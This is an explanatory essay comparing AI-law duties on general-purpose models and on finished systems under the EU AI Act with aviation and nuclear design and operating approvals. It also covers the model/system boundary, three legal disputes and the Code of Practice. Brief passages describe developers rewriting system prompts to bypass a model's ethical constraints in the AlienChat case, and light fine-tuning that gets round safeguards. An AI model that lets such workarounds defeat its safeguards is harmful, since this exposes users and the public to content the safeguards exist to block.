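# Model-level and system-level duties in AI law, compared with separate design certification and operating approval

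## How aviation and nuclear law approve a design and its operation separately

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly regulate general-purpose models separately from finished systems and their uses. A developer trains a general-purpose model once, and many companies can then build it into their own products. Model-level duties apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later does with it, while system-level duties apply to a finished system, such as a program that sorts job applications or one that helps a doctor read scans, or to a use of that system. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of duty, and US lawmakers have proposed duties at each level.

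For decades, aviation and nuclear law have used a division that resembles the one between model-level and system-level duties in AI law. In design certification, an authority finds that a design meets the safety rules. In operating approval, it separately permits a named party to operate something built to that design under stated conditions. Whether AI law already does the same or only shares the two-level structure depends on details of the older arrangements that the word "approval" tends to obscure.

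### The aircraft type, the aeroplane and the airline

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues all the approvals in the chain. Its certification rules treat design approvals, production approvals and airworthiness certificates separately, as *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* shows in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

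The manufacturer of a new airliner first applies for a type certificate. It gives the FAA drawings, analyses and the results of ground and flight tests. The FAA issues the certificate once it finds that the design meets the airworthiness standards for that class of aircraft. The certificate approves only the design and does not authorise anyone to fly a particular aeroplane, but it sets limits, such as maximum weights and speeds, for every aeroplane of the type.

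Engines receive their own type certificates. An engine maker can certify an engine once and sell it for several kinds of aircraft, but each aircraft manufacturer must still show that the engine works safely in its airframe. A certified engine is the closest aviation equivalent to a general-purpose AI model that other companies build into their products, although the engine's purpose is known. Aviation certification has always taken use into account. For small "primary category" aircraft, for example, the FAA may choose criteria that suit "the specific design and intended use", according to the regulation as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile.

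Each aeroplane that leaves the factory then needs an airworthiness certificate. For this, the FAA has to establish only that the aeroplane matches the certified design and is in condition for safe flight. If the manufacturer also holds a production certificate, which shows that the FAA has approved its factory and quality system, a new aeroplane qualifies without further evidence, although the FAA may still inspect it. The certificate stays with the aeroplane when it is sold.

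The airline also needs an operator certificate (an "air carrier certificate" in FAA usage). Before issuing one, the FAA examines the company's managers, manuals, crew training and maintenance. The operations specifications that come with the certificate list the aircraft types the airline may fly and the kinds of flight it may make with them. An airline that adds a type must normally complete at least 50 hours of proving flights before it carries paying passengers in it. So a jet can have valid type and airworthiness certificates even though the airline that bought it may not yet carry passengers in it.

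### A reactor design, a site and a final finding

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US power reactors. Under Part 50 of its regulations, the older route, it licenses each plant individually, issuing a construction permit and later an operating licence. In 1989 it added Part 52, which separates approval of the design from licensing of the plant. According to its opening section in the eCFR, Part 52 covers early site permits, standard design certifications, combined licences, standard design approvals and manufacturing licences.

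Under Part 52, the NRC certifies a reactor design by regulation. The vendor applies, NRC staff review the design, the public comments on it, and the certified design becomes an appendix to Part 52. The vendor does not need a site or a buyer. A company that wants to build the reactor then applies for a combined licence, which authorises named owners to build it at a named site and, conditionally, to operate it there. The application can refer to the certified design instead of justifying it again.

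After construction, the operator still may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its combined licence. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with its own criterion. A typical item might require the operator to run a pump and show that it delivers at least a stated flow.

The AP1000, a large pressurised-water reactor from Westinghouse, was the first design to go through the whole sequence. The NRC certified it on 27 January 2006 as Appendix D of Part 52 (NRC, 2007). Westinghouse then changed the design, and the changed version needed its own rule. On 30 December 2011 the NRC (2011) certified an amendment that filled in design information the original had left open and addressed the impact of a large aircraft. Combined licences for Vogtle Units 3 and 4, in Georgia, followed in February 2012 and are listed in *Opening Brief for Petitioners*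 (2012), which opponents filed in a court challenge.

Building Unit 3 took about a decade. The NRC made its last finding on 3 August 2022, in its short *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022). The document identifies the unit, the licence number and the licensees, including Southern Nuclear, the operator, and the City of Dalton, one of the owners. The same day, the NRC (2022) authorised Southern Nuclear to load fuel and begin operation. Unit 3 was the first reactor to reach that stage under a combined licence. It entered service in 2023, according to NRC's *Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness for Near Term Large Light-Water Reactor Deployment* (2026).

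The design kept changing during construction and startup of the two units. The NRC approved nearly 200 licence amendments in that period, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026).

### Whether the overhaul of US nuclear rules has changed the route

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. The main rules the NRC has adopted so far change how long approvals last and how fast it decides, but they keep the three-step sequence of Part 52.

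The NRC (2025) lengthened design certifications from 15 years to 40 for both existing and new designs, and the AP1000's now runs to 2046, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*. In October 2026 the NRC announced a renewal to 2066 for an updated version of the certification, which included lessons and design changes from Vogtle. EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026) reported that the NRC withdrew the renewal on 4 December after an adverse comment on a companion proposal. The earlier certification remains in place, without the updates. Because the NRC certifies designs by regulation, a public objection can delay a design before any particular plant is under review. Even with the renewal, a new applicant would still have needed approval for the safety, security and environmental questions specific to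 its site.

Another rule speeds up contested hearings on licence applications. Hearings used to wait for NRC staff to finish their technical review, but will now run alongside it, and most cases are due to end in about a year. The standards for applicants stay the same, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC has also opened a third route, Part 53, which is optional under the purpose clause in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53*. Part 53 applicants can also seek design certifications and combined licences under the filing rules in eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals*, so the NRC can still approve a design separately from its operation.

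Larger changes are still proposals. The main one, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, dates from July 2026, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for a final version around the turn of the year. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes two provisions that bear on the line between design and operation:

- Licensees could depart from some of the most tightly controlled design information, known as Tier 1, without seeking an exemption, provided they meet set criteria. The NRC draws here on Vogtle, where it thinks some of the changes that went through Tier 1 review may not have mattered to safety.
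- A company applying for a manufacturing licence, which approves a final design and the process for making many reactors to it, could submit its operational programmes for review at the same time. Later applicants could then refer to those programmes or use their own.

The second proposal would somewhat weaken the separation between design approval and operating approval, since the NRC would settle part of how a reactor is to run before anyone had applied to run one. It would be voluntary on both sides, and the NRC has not yet issued a manufacturing licence under Part 52. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) summarised a further package in September. That package would remove the expiry date from standard design approvals, which are lesser findings that NRC staff make without issuing a rule.

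### Six tests

Six features of these two systems can serve as tests for a law that seems to work the same way. A law may have some of these features and lack others, or have one only weakly.

Separate approval requires one legal approval for the design and another for its operation, each with its own holder and conditions. When the FAA revokes an airline's operator certificate, the manufacturer keeps its type certificate and other airlines can still fly the same type of aircraft.

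*Prior approval at each stage* means that the applicant cannot begin a stage until an authority, or a body it has authorised, approves. In the summer of 2022, for example, Southern Nuclear had already reported that the inspections and tests at Vogtle Unit 3 were complete, but it could not load fuel until the NRC agreed.

*Reliance* means that the second-stage decision-maker accepts the first stage's findings without examining them again. This provides most of the practical value of separate certification, because without it the applicant would go through the same review twice. Part 52 requires a strong form of reliance. When the NRC licenses a plant, it must treat matters it resolved in certifying the design as resolved. It may also find, when it issues the licence, that the applicant has already met some of the acceptance criteria in the certification. Under section 52.97, as reprinted by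 CustomsMobile, such a finding "will finally resolve" the point, and the licence omits that criterion.

An October 2026 rule lets reactor applicants use work from earlier federal authorisations as evidence, but not as a substitute for review by the NRC. Applicants under Parts 50 and 53 may use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised, which the NRC calls "direct leveraging" of those authorisations. They must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC still evaluates the commercial project independently, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

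*Conditions carried from design to operation* are limits that the authority sets when it approves a design and that also bind whoever operates it. An airliner's approved flight manual includes the weight and speed limits from its type certificate, and the crew must follow those limits whichever airline they work for.

A certificate covers the design that the authority examined, so a significant change requires *fresh review of the design*. In aviation, a major change needs either an amended type certificate or a supplemental one, which has its own subpart in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). This applies even if the company making the change had no part in the original design, as when a specialist firm converts passenger jets into freighters. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.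 Small changes need much less review. Every such system has to set a threshold for fuller review, and the NRC's July proposal is partly about where to set it.

Finally, regulators check *the operator's competence* separately from the machine. Section 52.97 requires the NRC to find that an applicant for a combined licence is technically and financially qualified for what the licence would authorise. A company with a certified design and a good site fails this test if it lacks the people or money to run a reactor.

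Prior approval and reliance probably matter most for the comparison. Without prior approval, the law imposes only two sets of duties, which may be strict but do not make anyone wait for permission. The two reviews may have little to do with each other if one does not rely on the other.

### Approval, self-assessment, disclosure and recall

Much safety law does not require prior approval. US carmakers, for example, certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can start selling them without government approval. Under this system, called self-assessment, the standards are binding and a false certification is unlawful, but the company that wants to sell the product decides whether it passes.

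Approval differs mainly in who decides, and much less in who does the testing. Southern Nuclear carried out the inspections and tests at Vogtle. The NRC (2022) said in the *Federal Register* that it based its finding mainly on its staff's review of the company's own notifications, together with staff inspections of the related work. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers make many findings on its behalf. An authority that relies this heavily on the applicant may give a poor approval, but it is still an approval as long as the company can't load fuel into the reactor until the authority has agreed.

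Disclosure is a lighter requirement than approval. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission can object that the document is incomplete or misleading, but it does not rule on whether the shares are a sound investment. A duty to publish a safety plan works in much the same way if no authority has to accept the plan. Outsiders get information they can act on, but the company still decides when to release its product.

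Some laws require advance notice but not approval. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and wait for a set period, which gives the authorities time to object. The companies may then merge unless the authorities take them to court, whereas an airline cannot start operating until the FAA approves it.

Recall, the power to withdraw a product after release, can accompany any of these arrangements. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, which it had certified two years earlier, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The US road-safety regulator can also order the recall of a car that it never approved. A recall power in a statute is therefore not evidence that the statute requires prior approval. When the authority is unsure about a product, a law that requires approval keeps it off the market, while a law that provides only for recall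 lets it stay on sale until the authority has grounds to act.

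## Where an AI model ends and an AI system begins

The FAA can certify an engine separately from an aircraft because it is clear which parts belong to the engine. A law that regulates AI models separately from AI systems needs a similar boundary between the two. That boundary affects which company owes which duty, and whether a change to a product counts as a change to the model inside it. The EU's AI Act defines AI systems in some detail but leaves AI models partly undefined.

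### The definitions in the AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input what outputs to produce. The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The system has some autonomy and may keep adapting after deployment. This definition is broad enough to cover both a chatbot and a program that ranks job applications.

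A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can become part of many systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A general-purpose AI system is based on such a model and can itself serve various purposes, either directly or as part of another system. For example, GPT-3.5 was a general-purpose model, and the ChatGPT service that ran on it was a general-purpose system. If a bank builds an assistant on the same model and restricts it to questions about accounts, the assistant is still an AI system but probably not a general-purpose one.

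Article 3 never defines "AI model" on its own. It uses the term to define a general-purpose AI model and a downstream provider, which is a company whose system integrates "an AI model". The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, did not add a definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks only a new wording for "safety component" and two definitions of smaller companies as changes to Article 3.

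Recital 97 of the EU AI Act comes closest to defining the boundary between a model and a system. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties. According to Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface, the recital's only example. When a provider releases its own system with its own model built in, the duties for models continue to apply alongside those for systems.

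The recital leaves at least one common arrangement unclear. It lists application programming interfaces (APIs) among the ways of putting a model on the market. With an API, a customer's software sends text to a model on the developer's computers and gets text back, so the customer never holds the model. But an API is also an interface, for programs rather than people. The Act treats what the developer sells this way as a model, even though the developer has already added something very like the component that turns a model into a system.

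Some of the Act's other definitions also blur the distinction between models and systems. Article 3 describes training data as data for training "an AI system", although training adjusts the model's parameters. It defines "substantial modification" for systems but not for models. This is probably because the drafters first wrote the Act for systems alone.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) classifies what the Act covers by whether it is a model or a system and whether its purpose is specific or general. The Act imposes model-level duties only for general-purpose models. A company that trains a neural network solely to find tumours in scans has no model-level duties, although the diagnostic software around the network may be a high-risk system. The boundary between model and system therefore matters mainly for general-purpose models, where it separates two sets of duties that often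 fall on different companies.

### How the model became a separate legal object

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal covered AI systems and sorted them by intended purpose. It was modeled on EU product-safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and the law sets requirements for that purpose. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues explain in *Lineage Entries* that technology with many shifting purposes did not fit a framework designed for narrow uses.

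The Council, which represents the member states, tried to solve the problem while still regulating systems rather than models. In May 2022 its French presidency proposed a definition of general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The position that the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 added a Title IA for general-purpose AI systems, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records. Some of the requirements for high-risk systems would have applied to these systems, but only after an implementing act specified how.

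The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which put the Council's text on general-purpose AI before ministers, is dated 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot often gets the credit for bringing general-purpose AI into the law, but its effect came later, when it helped to move the debate from systems to the models underneath them.

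In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a position that kept a definition of general-purpose systems and added one for the "foundation model", which a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The reason for the new definition, according to a proposed recital quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, was that countless downstream systems can reuse a single foundation model. The vocabulary was still unsettled. Fieldfisher quoted the definition as "an AI model", while Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* quoted it as "an AI system model".

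In the negotiations that followed, Parliament wanted public disclosures for all foundation models. The Council preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct because it feared that binding rules would hold back young European companies. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models. The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and sets tiered rules for general-purpose AI models, separate from the rules for high-risk systems.

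Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues (2024) examined the competing terms and favoured defining foundation models by their general capabilities, as measured by standardised evaluations. The Act also uses capabilities, but provides no standard way to measure them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use training compute and the kind of output as rough indicators of generality. Lenhart and colleagues point out that the guidelines do not explain what it means to perform tasks "competently". The guidelines mainly help to decide whether a model is general enough to regulate, and a company that is sure of the answer may still not know which parts of its product belong to the model.

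### The OECD's changing use of the word "model"

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for an existing definition that would settle the boundary between the two. They searched three academic databases for papers published since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also searched more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, some of them in Chinese.

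Together, the two searches produced 83 definitions of AI systems and 43 of AI models, counting related terms in both cases. The counts are rough because some definitions appear in both searches and many official ones paraphrase each other. The academic search was also limited to English. Still, the imbalance matches the AI Act, which defines AI systems in full but defines only general-purpose AI models.

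Most official definitions derive from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which borrowed from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, a model is the part of a program that represents how the world works. A self-driving car might use one to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, while another part of the program decides whether to brake.

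The OECD's 2019 framework kept that division. A model represented the system's environment, and a separate "operational logic" turned inputs into outputs. In 2022 the OECD merged the two. Its diagram put "AI model" where the operational logic had been, although the accompanying text still described the model as a representation. The OECD's 2024 document also counted "various kinds of input-output functions", including neural networks, as models, and called the model a core component of the system. Sun and colleagues found five different descriptions of a model in that document.

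The newer meaning suits large language models, which perform most of a chatbot's functions and are not obviously models *of* anything once developers have fine-tuned them into assistants. But it also leaves little difference between a model and a system, since the AI Act defines a system by its ability to work out outputs from inputs. This did little harm for the OECD, which had deliberately left liability to national law. EU legislators, however, used its vocabulary to decide who owes which duties. According to Sun and colleagues, the Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers do not clearly define an AI model either.

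Their own proposal is narrow and limited to neural networks. They define a model as "trained parameters and their architecture". The parameters, often called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The architecture specifies exactly how to combine them with an input, and the definition includes it because the numbers alone cannot produce an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects them to each other and to any other components.

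Sun and colleagues based this definition on three criteria drawn from the OECD's 2024 text. To count as part of a model, an item had to be a core component for producing outputs, and its parameters had to change during training and usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these criteria to two questions, whether the item is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Dropping the requirement of fixed parameters probably makes the test more durable, since a model that kept learning in use would otherwise be hard to classify.

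The proposal treats training data as part of the model, because it shapes the parameters, and data that the product looks up during use as part of the system. The proposal has no legal force, but it is consistent with recital 97, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the Commission could adopt it by updating its guidelines, without amending the Act.

### Five components near the boundary

The table applies the test of Sun and colleagues to five common parts of AI products.

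| Component | What it does | Trained parameters? | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions from the developer | No | System |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adjusts an otherwise unchanged model through a small set of added parameters | Yes | Model |
| Output filter | Checks answers and blocks some of them | Sometimes | Unclear |
| Retrieval store | Holds documents that the product looks up while answering | No | System |
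| Agent scaffold | Gives a model memory, planning steps and tools | Mostly no | System |

A developer can make a chatbot more permissive by writing a new system prompt or by training an adapter on permissive conversations. The resulting behaviour may be much the same, but only the adapter changes the model. The test therefore depends on how the developer made a change, not on how much the change matters. This makes it easy to apply, since an engineer can check whether the parameters are different. It also means that a law requiring fresh review whenever the model changes would not cover a drastic new system prompt.

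Measuring how much the parameters changed does not solve this. Light fine-tuning needs very little computing power but can make a model behave quite differently and even get around its safeguards, while a much larger update may change little. The AI Act has separate rules on when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

The proposal is weakest in how it classifies output filters. Some filters are lists of forbidden words, which clearly belong to the system. Others are neural networks trained to recognise, for example, instructions for making a weapon. Sun and colleagues say that filters with trained parameters may be part of the model, but they treat filters as system components when discussing EU law.

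Another of their rules may solve this problem. They count several trained parts as one model if they work together to produce a single output and cannot do so alone. An adapter meets this condition, as do the "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into specialised sections with a mechanism that chooses between them. A trained filter does not, because it can classify text without the main model. It is better to treat it as a second model in the same system.

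Retrieval raises a similar complication. The retrieved documents are data, so they are not part of the model, but many retrieval tools use a small neural network to find relevant passages, and that network would count as a model too. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the documents, or the tools that an agent uses, are part of the system. A company's own database on its own server seems to be, but this is less clear for the public web.

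In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission explains that an AI agent usually has some form of interface, which makes it a system, and typically contains a general-purpose model. The rules for systems and the rules for general-purpose models then both apply. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether to classify it as a model with systemic risk. That decision may therefore depend on what the model can do inside a scaffold that someone else could build.

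### Three disputes over where the fault lay

Sun and colleagues discuss three real disputes in which it mattered whether the problem lay in a model or in what someone had built around it. The disputes show what can depend on this boundary, but none arose under the AI Act, so they don't tell us how an EU court would draw it.

AlienChat was a Chinese companion chatbot that ran on another company's large language model. It had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, when police detained its two developers in April 2024, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). A Shanghai court found obscene material in 3,618 (29%) of 12,495 chats sampled from 150 paying users. In September 2025 it sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, according to China Daily.

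The developers argued that the model could already produce sexual text and that their app only gave users access to it. The court relied on what they had added. It found that they had written and rewritten system prompts to get past the model's ethical constraints. They had also set up popularity rankings and rewards that helped the content spread, according to Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. In January 2026 the appeal court adjourned the case to get expert opinions on the technical issues.

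Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the developers changed the system but not the model, which is consistent with the verdict. The case is weaker evidence on how to divide responsibility between companies. Only the app's developers were on trial, so the court did not have to decide whether the model's maker should have made the constraints harder to bypass.

OpenAI provided both the model and the service when the Italian data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. Among other things, the authority found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms. OpenAI restored the service the following month after adding disclosures and ways for users to exercise their rights, and the authority later fined it €15 million. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data it had already used for training.

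The authority's order applied to the service, but part of its complaint concerned data that had already shaped the model's parameters. OpenAI controlled both the service and the model, so it could in principle change either. If an Italian company had been running the chatbot on OpenAI's model, it could have rewritten its privacy notice or shut the service down, but it could not have retrained the model. An order about training data is therefore of little use unless it applies to whoever controls the model.

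Clearview AI sold a face-search service in the United States. By 2024 it had collected more than 50 billion images from the web and turned the faces into strings of numbers, called embeddings, that its software could match against a new photograph. The company maintained that its recognition algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the database. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also treated the two separately. It barred Clearview from giving most private companies in the country access to the database, and from giving anyone in Illinois access for five years, but still allowed it to sell the algorithm without the database.

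Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia concluded that the embeddings were themselves biometric data about identifiable people, so privacy law applied to them. Sun and colleagues' definition places the database in the system and the algorithm in the model. It does not determine whether embeddings are biometric data, but it helps to show how far the American settlement went. The settlement's restrictions on the database did not cover Clearview's use of people's faces in images from the web to train the algorithm.

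### Safeguards outside the weights

A narrow definition of the model can lead a regulator to misjudge its risks, because developers train only some safe behaviour into the weights. They also rely on filters, monitoring and limits on who can use a product. A regulator that examined only the weights might judge a model too dangerous even though the company offers it only behind strong filters. It might also approve a well-behaved model that becomes harmful once another company, such as the one behind AlienChat, writes prompts to get around its training.

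AI developers' own documents now usually seem to cover more than the model alone. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system cards" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the older name for Gemini 3 Pro, but its model card also covers product-level safety filters.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider can meet a duty that attaches to its model partly by adding components that belong to a system. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. The accompanying code of practice lists input and output filters and gradual release through an API among the suitable measures.

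Sun and colleagues see no contradiction here. They think a provider that sells a model together with its filters still has a model provider's duties, whatever it calls the package. They see the boundary as a way to ensure that someone is responsible for each duty, and they would revise or abandon it if it no longer matched who controls what. They expect it to work for at least five to ten years, which seems optimistic given how quickly agents have changed the way companies build AI products.

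Their answer works well for deciding who owes the duties, but it is less helpful for deciding what an evaluator should test. A test of the whole system may reveal little about the weights alone, which are what a thief, or anyone who downloads an openly released model, would have. A company that buys access through an API may also get different filters from those in the developer's own chatbot. A test result therefore holds only for the combination of model and safeguards that the evaluator examined.

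This limits how far regulators can rely on earlier findings. A hospital regulator could hardly rely on a finding that a model refuses dangerous requests without knowing whether a filter was running during the test and whether the hospital's product still has it. Sun and colleagues support a proposal that each provider state in its documentation exactly where it considers its model to end. That would give later reviewers something to check, but each provider would choose its own boundary, and no equivalent of the FAA would approve it.

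## What the EU requires of general-purpose models

Chapter V of the AI Act (Articles 51 to 56) sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and later articles let the European Commission enforce them. Under the Act, no equivalent of the FAA approves the model itself.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it has no office in Europe. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

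### Two classes of model

The EU places a basic set of duties on providers of every general-purpose model. It adds further duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models or from others with a similar impact.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, according to the Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the rules if it performs only a narrow range of tasks, and one below it can be covered if it is versatile enough.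 The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Article 51 of the Act puts a general-purpose model in the upper class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Digital Omnibus did not change that number, as the amended text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows, but the Commission can change it without a new law.

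Outsiders can often estimate where a model falls. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training program performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

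6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. By the same rule, a model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the lower threshold of 10^23.

Developers plan both numbers before training starts, so they usually know early that a model will cross the threshold. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects its discussions with the provider to begin while the model is still in development.

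A provider can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission agrees, the additional duties end when it notifies the provider of its decision. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of up to 60 independent experts. A simple majority of the panel must support an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, including test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The threshold is therefore a quick way to find the most capable models.

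### What every provider owes

Article 53 contains four duties. First, the provider must keep technical documentation on how it built, trained and tested the model, including the computing resources and energy it used. Second, it must give another set of documents to companies that want to build the model into their systems, because they need the information to meet their own duties. These documents cover matters such as the tasks the model suits, its acceptable uses and the technical requirements for integrating it.

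The two other duties concern training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets rightsholders opt their works out of certain kinds of text and data mining, and the provider must use up-to-date technology to find and respect those opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the training content, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before releasing the model.

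Model providers must send their technical documentation to the AI Office only when the office asks for it, and national authorities can request it through the office. A provider might therefore keep its file for years without any official reading it, whereas a vendor seeking design certification for a reactor must send the NRC its analyses before the review can begin.

Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it without paying, and its provider must publish the weights, the architecture and usage information. The exemption never covers a model with systemic risk, because a provider that has published the weights can do little to limit misuse later. Such a provider may have to assess the model's risks before release, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the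 AI Act*.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, exempt open-source | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
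| Notification and the duties in Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model seldom takes on these duties, because the Commission's guidelines set a high threshold for treating it as the provider of a new model.

### The additional duties for systemic risk

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. It must also protect the model and the hardware it is stored on from attack, including theft of the weights.

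The duties in Article 55 concern outcomes and effort. The article doesn't list tests that a model must pass or set a maximum level of risk. An aircraft manufacturer can look up how much load a wing must bear, but the Act contains no comparable number for models.

### How the Code of Practice fills in the steps

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing procedure. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 companies, researchers and others took part. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a longer chapter on safety and security for providers whose models carry systemic risk.

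Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and control the risks of its models in general. The framework includes acceptance criteria, which define measurable levels for each type of risk, usually in terms of what a model can do, and state which levels the company would accept. A criterion for biological weapons might concern how much a model helps an untrained person carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure.

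The company then applies the framework to a particular model. It must always consider four kinds of risk: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its criteria, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or withhold the model.

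Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model as well. The company can do without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched seriously and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can credibly test, for example, whether a model would help someone make bioweapons.

The company records its findings in a model report, along with its reasons for thinking the risk is acceptable. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model is released, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. After release, the company keeps watching for problems. The code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, from two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds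 of harm.

Under the code, model providers assess their own compliance, much as US carmakers do, but they have more discretion because they also write much of the standard they must meet. The AI Office can challenge criteria that seem too lax.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Soares reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the other signatories in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

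Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, and the Commission may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. But following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to assume that the provider complies unless they could show otherwise. Companies that do not sign have the same duties and must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

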